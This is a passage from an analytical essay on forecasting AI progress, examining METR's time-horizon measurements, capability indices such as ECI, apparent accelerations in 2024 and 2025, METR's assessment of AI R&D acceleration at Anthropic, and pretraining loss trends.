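The errors differed from model to model. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, a difference of almost two doublings. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time across all models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

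A change of tasks could do this if the added short tasks were harder for AI than their length suggests and the added long ones were easier. Short tasks largely determine a weak model's horizon and long tasks a strong model's, so the older models' horizons would fall and the newer models' would rise. METR gives a similar but less specific explanation. It had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and reflect a slightly different trend. METR considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the change has slightly altered the quantity being estimated. "Time horizon" therefore refers to different predicates before and after January 2026, although they are much closer than green and grue.

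The revision is a flawed experiment in resampling. METR switched testing software at the same time. When it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, though METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the switch. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models. On the other hand, 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite in some form, so an entirely new set might have moved the trend further. METR's 95% intervals, which allow for the choice of tasks, run from 129 to 211 days on the old suite and from 107 to 161 on the new one.

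METR is least sure of the lengths of the tasks that matter most for the newest models. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's check found that the doubling time changes little even with large errors in task lengths, but an error confined to long tasks would affect it more. If those tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the newest models' horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two while GPT-4's stayed the same, which would account for one of the doublings on the chart. In METR's January note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

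### One dataset, three doubling times

The doubling time in the revised data also depends on where the trend line starts. Suppose a forecaster starts with the 320-minute time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends the trend by one year.

| Models used to fit the line | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
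| From 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The highest projection is almost five times the lowest, though all three lines come from one dataset. METR had not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so it kept its old estimates for them. Growth looks faster the later the line starts, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and METR published no interval for the 89-day figure.

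Fitting a straight line from 2019 assumes that the same process ran throughout. Starting in 2024 makes sense if something changed around then, and a forecaster should be able to say what it was. Otherwise the start date is like the date in the definition of grue, and the forecaster can move it to get almost any answer between 19 and 93 hours.

### Cotra's forecast and the twelve-hour model

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was near the low end of that range. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, after Opus 4.6's twelve-hour result, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

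No measured time horizon had yet passed 24 hours. Cotra was reacting to the time horizon more than doubling in two and a half months, and to Opus 4.6's results on long tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The 12-hour estimate also depended on the choice of curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry replaced the standard curve with several reasonable alternatives, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives gave shorter 50% horizons for recent models.

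Barry showed why by altering the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered model did at least as well on every task, yet its estimated 50% horizon, METR's main measure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails easy tasks, and the standard curve can only fit those failures with a gentler slope, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

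Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the highest horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many overestimates, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to include many who were lucky. Correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% under the standard curve, though Barry warns against relying on those numbers. The correction depends on adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

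Even so, the slope changes much less than the horizon. Opus 4.6 came out 27 months after the November 2023 GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.6 minutes. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time between the two models was about 108 days. With one of Barry's corrected values, 7 hours 38 minutes, it was about 118 days. The horizon falls by more than a third, but the doubling time rises by only about a tenth, because the two models are about seven doublings apart. Kwa and colleagues' argument for trusting the slope therefore still holds for errors in one model's horizon, but not for a change of tasks that shifts the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions.

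By then the suite also had too few long tasks to measure the models well. The upper end of Opus 4.6's 95% interval was 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite. In May, METR labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable because of this shortage.

### Results from the longer tasks

Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, alongside a capability index of METR's own. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks of about a working week. Taking that as 40 hours, one can check the earlier projections:

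| Projection | Horizon |
|---|---|
| The 2025 line's 207-day doubling, starting from o3's 110 minutes | 13 hours |
| Cotra in January, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Models from 2023, starting from Opus 4.5 | 37 hours |
| Models from 2024, starting from Opus 4.5 | 93 hours |
| Cotra in March, for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours |

The long-run line was too low by a factor of three. Cotra's January median was also too low, though 40 hours was within the range Cotra considered plausible. The line through the newest models was too high by more than a factor of two. Cotra's March guess also looks too high, though a few weeks of the year remain.

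The line from 2023 came closest, but the match is partly luck, because a working week is a rounded figure and METR measured it on different tasks. METR also plots models by release date, and Astra came out before the November post, so growth by release date was somewhat faster than the comparison suggests. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the 131 and 89 days of the January data.

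Some earlier forecasts had been too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt described arguments that had seemed fairly compelling for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, as developers greatly expanded training by trial and error. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, or about three and a half on the revised tasks. Forecasters who expected a break from the trend in 2025 were too early, but forecasts that used the long-run trend in 2026 were too low. The record is reason to expect exponential growth to continue for a year or so, but not to be confident in any one rate.

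### Why the growth might be exponential

Time horizons may be growing because models make fewer fatal mistakes per hour of work. Suppose a model makes these mistakes at a constant rate λ per hour, where hours are the time the work would take a person. Its chance of finishing a task of length t without one is e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ, and halving λ doubles the horizon. Models would become able to do short tasks first because those give them fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

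Transcripts give this some support. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by the November 2023 GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is also rough because o1 could solve the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

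However, a constant rate of mistakes does not fit the success curves. It would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Differences between tasks of the same length could explain the larger gap. According to METR's chart page, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread evenly over its working time.

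Even if the rate were constant, this account would only replace one exponential with another, because it doesn't explain why λ should halve at regular intervals. The explanation has to come from what developers do. Kwa and colleagues expected training in agentic work, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed up the trend, and thought limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

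The other proposed mechanism is practice on similar tasks. Developers train models extensively on problems that a program can grade, and every task in METR's original suite was of this type. Kwa concedes in the January note that to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance with such tasks, METR would essentially have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard.

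*How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models in 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in that range. A developer who trained models on work resembling half of those tasks could have shifted the published frontier without intending to.

Barry looked for a cruder form of this by leaving out the 34 tasks that METR had listed publicly. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter, which is plausible because Opus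 4.6 is also unusually good at tasks of this type elsewhere. But Barry's check can only detect exposure to the public tasks themselves, because practice on similar tasks would raise scores on public and private tasks alike.

If models are improving mainly through practice on automatically marked tasks, the trend should continue as long as developers can produce ever longer tasks of that kind, but it would be little evidence about work that no program can mark. The improvement would be more general if it came from models making fewer mistakes per hour. The time-horizon chart can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict rising scores on METR's tasks.

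### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This was roughly true across the original suite, where human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Much of that fit comes from the wide range of task lengths, from a second to 30 hours. The relationship can disappear over narrower ranges, as Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. Kwa's note cites this result, which METR cannot explain.

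How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR had outside contractors and the software's own maintainers make the same small set of changes to METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A five-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore be only 17 minutes to an hour for someone who knows the code, so an employer can't use it to judge whether AI could do tasks that take an experienced employee five hours.

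This problem also affects slopes when the error varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. SWE-bench's task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. Those estimates fall furthest below the contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

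*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, explicitly treats the doubling as a measurement, not a law. One reason it gives is that researchers still dispute what counts as the same task for models from different eras.

A more basic problem is that very long tasks may not be single tasks. Cotra observes that people usually break a month of programming into pieces, which several people can often work on at once. METR already does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because deciding how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring task length by the calendar time a large team would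 need instead, which would change the lengths of long tasks much more than those of short ones and so bend the trend line.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update also included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

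Both tasks matter for forecasts of automated AI research, because researchers have to decide what is worth testing as well as write the code. They also weaken the case for treating the time horizon as a measure of general ability, because a model that can complete a week of well-specified programming but can't design a useful evaluation doesn't have a one-week horizon for research.

But the results don't show that judgment is improving slowly. Like the chance-level scores of early language models, a count of zero useful designs can hide steady progress. METR would need to repeat the task with later models, and preferably score how close each design comes to being useful, before anyone could fit a trend.

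Earlier evidence on messier work is mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. METR later found that time horizons also grew exponentially in other domains, from very different starting points. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

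Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam estimated from benchmarks that the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes for its internal work. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a capability index instead of using METR's measurements. Still, this is evidence about the work that forecasters care about, whereas even the messiest tasks in METR's original suite were marked automatically. Maintainers also rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, which suggests the same gap in level between benchmarks and real work but does not clearly show a difference in the rate of improvement.

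### What can be projected

The best-supported projection is for self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks that a program can score. The exponential trend on these tasks held when part of the task suite changed and when alternative curves were fitted, and it has continued through more than a year of new models. The growth rate is much less certain. The 131-day and 110-day doubling times imply that the horizon will grow seven- to tenfold in a year, but forecasters should allow for more error than that range suggests, because each revision of the tasks has changed the estimate.

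A working month of 167 hours is about two doublings up from 40 hours. At those two rates, the frontier would reach it between early July and mid-August 2027. At the original seven-month rate, it would take until January 2028. All of these dates are earlier than mid-2029, the central estimate that Kwa and colleagues made in 2025. However, they are dates for succeeding half the time, and some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. To estimate a horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need a much larger suite, with about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

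A forecast for another kind of work needs a starting horizon measured on that work rather than on METR's tasks, because horizons for software and visual computer use differ by a factor of 40 to 100. Using METR's growth rate is more defensible, since METR found similar trends in several domains, but Naam's figures are a reason not to use it for the everyday work of an AI company.

Forecasts of time horizons of many months or years have little support. There is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But Kwa notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly this happens can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Tasks of this length are also undefined. Most months-long human projects involve other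 people, and METR's original suite had no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. A forecast of when a model will reach a three-year horizon must first specify whether the model gets feedback from a manager or works alone.

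## Composite capability indices and apparent accelerations

METR's time horizon covers only software, machine-learning and security tasks. To measure AI ability more generally, analysts usually combine many benchmarks into a *capability index*, which gives each model a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest ECI score has risen nearly linearly over time, at a rate that about doubled in 2024. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the index also became about twice as fast in late 2025, and some forecasters have concluded from this that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Whether they are right depends on what a point on the index means and whose models the trend includes.

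### How the index combines benchmarks

Averaging raw scores would not work, because few models have taken the same tests, and a model that took only easy ones would come out ahead. The method behind ECI, which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, estimates the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

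Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A model half a unit more capable scores 82% if the slope is 3, and 95% if the slope is 6.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. The calculation does not use release dates, so the researchers did not build in the steady rise of about 0.55 units a year that they found at the frontier.

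A single capability score hides differences between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming test SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more programming tests would therefore favour Anthropic's models. Test-makers can also change the weights by accident, because the method treats each benchmark as a single item. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count roughly twice.

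### What a point on the index means

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if an analyst adds the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or divides them all by some number and multiplies every slope by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index puts them at about 130 and 150. GPT-5 is therefore 46% higher on one scale and about 15% higher on the other, and neither percentage is meaningful. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a trend is linear or whether its rate of improvement has doubled.

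The spacing of the points is a more serious problem. Let H = e^C and T = e^D. The formula for the score then becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^α),

which is METR's success curve, with H as the time horizon and T as the length of the task. Every predicted score is the same as before. But a frontier that rises in a straight line when measured by C rises exponentially when measured by H. Since both versions fit the benchmark scores exactly equally well, the scores can't show which has equal steps. To call progress "linear" or "accelerating" is partly to make a claim about the scale.

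Lewis, who compared ECI's chart with METR's, concludes that there is no good vertical axis for general AI ability. Psychologists face the same difficulty with IQ. Test-makers defined the IQ scale so that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. ECI's scale is set by a logistic curve, which treats equal steps on a benchmark's logit scale as equal amounts of capability. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores just as well and give steps of different sizes.

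Some comparisons stay the same under any change of spacing. These include the order of the models, the times two developers take to cross the same stretch of the scale, and the ratio of growth rates across a sudden break. Suppose C rises at a rate r₁ just before some date and r₂ just after it. On a smoothly stretched scale g(C), the rates are g′(C)r₁ and g′(C)r₂, and their ratio is still r₂/r₁.

This helps less than it seems to, because analysts can't observe the rate just before and just after a date. They fit lines to a year or more of scattered model scores, and two straight lines with a break between them can fit a smooth curve quite well. The scale itself might also have a kink, if the index depends on one kind of benchmark below a certain level and another kind above it.

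### Justifying the scale by its predictions

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale can earn trust through what it predicts. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. The fitted relationship was

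time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214. An index that predicts results on tasks outside its own benchmarks measures more than the quirks of those benchmarks.

However, this is better evidence for the order of the models than for the spacing between them. Lewis replaced the models' ECI scores with their ranks and found that the two correlated at about 0.97. A scale that kept the order but stretched some of the gaps would probably predict time horizons nearly as well. METR's success curve also has the same mathematical form as ECI's, so agreement between them can't show that the form is right.

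A harder test is to predict models beyond the range used in the fit. According to Ho and colleagues, a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The index does much worse at predicting work inside AI companies. Naam found that time horizons extrapolated with ECI were far too long for such work. Forecasters therefore have some reason to use the index to predict results on benchmarks and METR's tasks, but little reason to conclude from a doubled slope that AI is becoming useful twice as fast.

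### The 2024 break

Ho and colleagues also wrote a program to detect accelerations. It fits two straight lines to the frontier and selects the date at which they meet. On the real data, the lines met in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after. The ratio, 1.95, was just below the threshold of two that the researchers had set.

They then ran the program on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the series. If a real doubling happened in one period out of five and the program never missed it, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the program to decide what to investigate.

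In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves on the four metrics mentioned in the first section. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

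That finding held under four ways of choosing the models, including one that corrects for how often companies release them. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis doesn't give a precise rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training.

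Separating reasoning models from other models is better than dividing the data at an arbitrary date, because the category reflects a change in how developers train and run models. Still, Epoch AI chose this division after seeing the results. Testing each curve on later results doesn't remove the benefit of hindsight, since a forecaster in 2023 probably wouldn't have planned a second line for models that did not exist. The division also combines several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computation per answer, and models that write out their reasoning. A forecaster who extends the steeper line has to assume that whichever of these changes mattered can continue at the same pace.

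### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The main evidence for the 2025 break is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, and compared the year from October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

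| METR's estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The size of a reported acceleration depends on the baseline. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's baseline covers 19 months, so if Anthropic was already speeding up towards the end of that period, its progress in October 2026 was less than twice as fast as in October 2025.

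METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The judgment deserves weight because METR took no payment and saw far more than other outsiders have. But other analysts can test only the AECI part, since they can't rescore the hidden results or try them with different models.

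The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) draws far-reaching conclusions from these estimates. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubled while compute grew at its old rate, progress in training methods must have sped up perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because the estimates are uncertain. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so on a simple economic model their labour must have sped up by the square of that, roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches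 superintelligence within a year.

Squaring magnifies any error in the first number. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that better methods used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. With the same shares, and before allowing for harder ideas, METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 gives a labour speed-up of about 3, and its upper figure of 3 gives 16 to 25. The argument also depends on an AECI point in 2026 being equal to one in 2024, and benchmark scores can't confirm that assumption about spacing.

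### Two laboratories, one frontier

A frontier can bend even if no laboratory changes pace. In this invented example, laboratory A gains 10 points every year and laboratory B gains 20:

| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 150 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 160 | 180 | 180 |

The frontier's rate of improvement doubles in year 3, when B catches up with A. An analyst who looked only at the last column might search for a discovery that year to explain the change and find none. The maximum of several straight lines can only bend upward, and it stops bending once the fastest-improving laboratory leads. A forecaster who expected the rate to double again would be wrong here, because no laboratory is improving faster than 20 points a year.

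AI revenue shows a similar pattern. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay in Benjamin Todd's newsletter, puts growth in leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing steadily at 3 to 4 times a year, and Anthropic at about 10 times. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

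On capability indices, the trend lines for individual laboratories did bend, but at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) commented on METR's report and separated the ECI frontier by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and OpenAI then led for a while. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, in both the ordinary ECI and Anthropic's version. The frontier's pace did not double both times. For example, if OpenAI went from 10 points a year to 20, and Anthropic later went from 12 to 24, the frontier's rate would rise only from 20 to 24 when Anthropic took the lead.

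The capabilities that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 allow a rough check of the first break:

| Developer | Models | Period | Units gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 0.71 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 0.43 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | June 2024 to May 2025 | 0.49 |

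OpenAI's rate rose far more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's nearly fivefold increase is probably too high, since it depends on only three models, but the contrast supports nostalgebraist. It also counts against the idea that a kink in the scale produced the whole 2024 break, because a kink at a particular level should have bent both companies' lines. OpenAI went from 1.77 to 2.28 in about seven months, between GPT-4o and the full release of o1, while Anthropic took eleven months to go from 1.81 to 2.26. However the scale is spaced, OpenAI covered almost the same range faster.

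From this pattern, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later break may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted a year after OpenAI. The usual explanation for the 2025 break is that AI agents now help write code and run experiments. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's similar break in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

The timing is a problem for this suggestion, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training. The resemblance between the two breaks also doesn't show that they had the same cause. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't compare the two explanations directly. But nostalgebraist's account would help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's earlier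 speed-up had already raised the baseline. METR offers two other explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### Leaving out model families

Even among Anthropic's own models, the result depends on which ones the line includes. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single upward step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. In Mowshowitz's view, adding the internal models in METR's report rules that out. It also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

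A step combined with a smaller change of slope is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several times with different sets of models. Without the smaller Sonnet models, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, gave a ratio of 1.69.

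These readings agree about the past year but not about the next one. METR's recent line rises about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Suppose the index gained 29 points last year:

| Explanation of the gain | One-off jump | Underlying yearly rate | Forecast gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress only | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| A jump, and progress 1.63 times as fast | 4 | 25 | 25 |
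| A jump only | 14 | 15 | 15 |

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that unusually high compute might explain the jump, in which case progress could fall back to a slower pace. It notes that leaked information described the model as larger than the Opus models. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch AI's. This can't explain the whole break, because the break also appears in the ordinary ECI.

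The acceleration persists without Mythos. When dprkay removed Mythos and most of the Sonnet models, the remaining recent models rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two rates can't both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. One explanation is that Anthropic was using Mythos to train its smaller models, which would let them catch up for a while. If so, extending the Opus line alone would overestimate the lasting rate of progress.

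After trying these versions, dprkay still thought that METR was right about a rate of roughly two, but that Anthropic had reached it only recently and that the rate was about 1.5 for much of 2026. There are too few models to distinguish this from METR's single break in October 2025. The re-plots make an unchanged underlying rate hard to defend, but they are compatible with many different forecasts.

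### How much agreement between indices counts

ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon all accelerated in 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence. The mathematics index and ECI both include FrontierMath, and all three metrics cover many of the same models. Developers also train models heavily on programming and mathematics, which can raise all three metrics without improving performance on other work.

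A standard formula shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of extra measures. If m measures have equally large errors, and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measures. With three measures and a correlation of 0.8, that is only about 1.15. Nobody knows the true correlation for these indices, but the shared models and training targets are reason to expect a high one.

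Lewis proposes an error that ECI and METR's curve might share. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis estimates that their slopes in ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The new benchmarks may therefore have shifted what ECI measures towards the skills that reasoning models were built for. METR's task suite similarly combines single-step actions with longer tasks. A small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in success on long tasks, as it does with exact match on long answers. If METR's curve does not account for this difference, progress will seem to speed up when models move from single-step actions to longer tasks, which they also did around 2024.

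Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. WeirdML V2 is a single test without such a join, and it shows no acceleration, which fits the explanation. But the result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, because developers had not trained for the test's conditions. Anthropic's models crossed the same stretch slowly, which is evidence against a simple kink but not against a tilt towards reasoning models, which OpenAI released first.

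METR now has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. How much evidence it adds depends on how much its tasks differ from the benchmarks in ECI and from what developers train on. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026. Because it involves no benchmark questions, it is a more independent check on whether progress has sped up, though at a different company.

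Later models will be better evidence about the cause than another index built from the same tests. If Anthropic's break was a delayed version of OpenAI's, its line should stay roughly straight at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the cause is AI doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper, and other developers with comparable models should speed up too. Until those results are available, extending each laboratory's line separately and taking the highest is a better way to forecast than extending the bend in the combined frontier.

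## Pretraining loss, scaling laws and the 2026 trend break

Pretraining loss is the strongest candidate in AI for a quantity that is lawlike in Goodman's sense, meaning that past cases are evidence about new ones. It follows some of the most regular curves in the field, and measuring it doesn't require choosing tasks, timing people doing them, or relying on an answer key that could contain mistakes.

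On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. His chart shows loss falling much faster in 2026 than in the years before. Scaling laws relate loss to computing power, not to time or ability, so they don't imply that loss will keep falling at the new rate or that models will become more capable at a similar rate.

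OpenAI reports loss as *log-perplexity*, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91 on OpenAI's data, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model's was about 0.76. GPT-4 therefore gave the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of e^(−0.91), or about 40%, and the later model gave it about 47%.

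A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because predictable tokens take less space to store. GPT-4 would need about 1.3 bits to store each token, and the later model 1.1. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data.

### Loss and compute

Developers can lower the loss with a larger model or more training text, and both take more computing power. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured the effect of each for OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When compute C was the only limit, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. They concluded that developers should use that tenfold increase to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only about 1.9 times as much text.

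At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). One of their methods was to fit the equation

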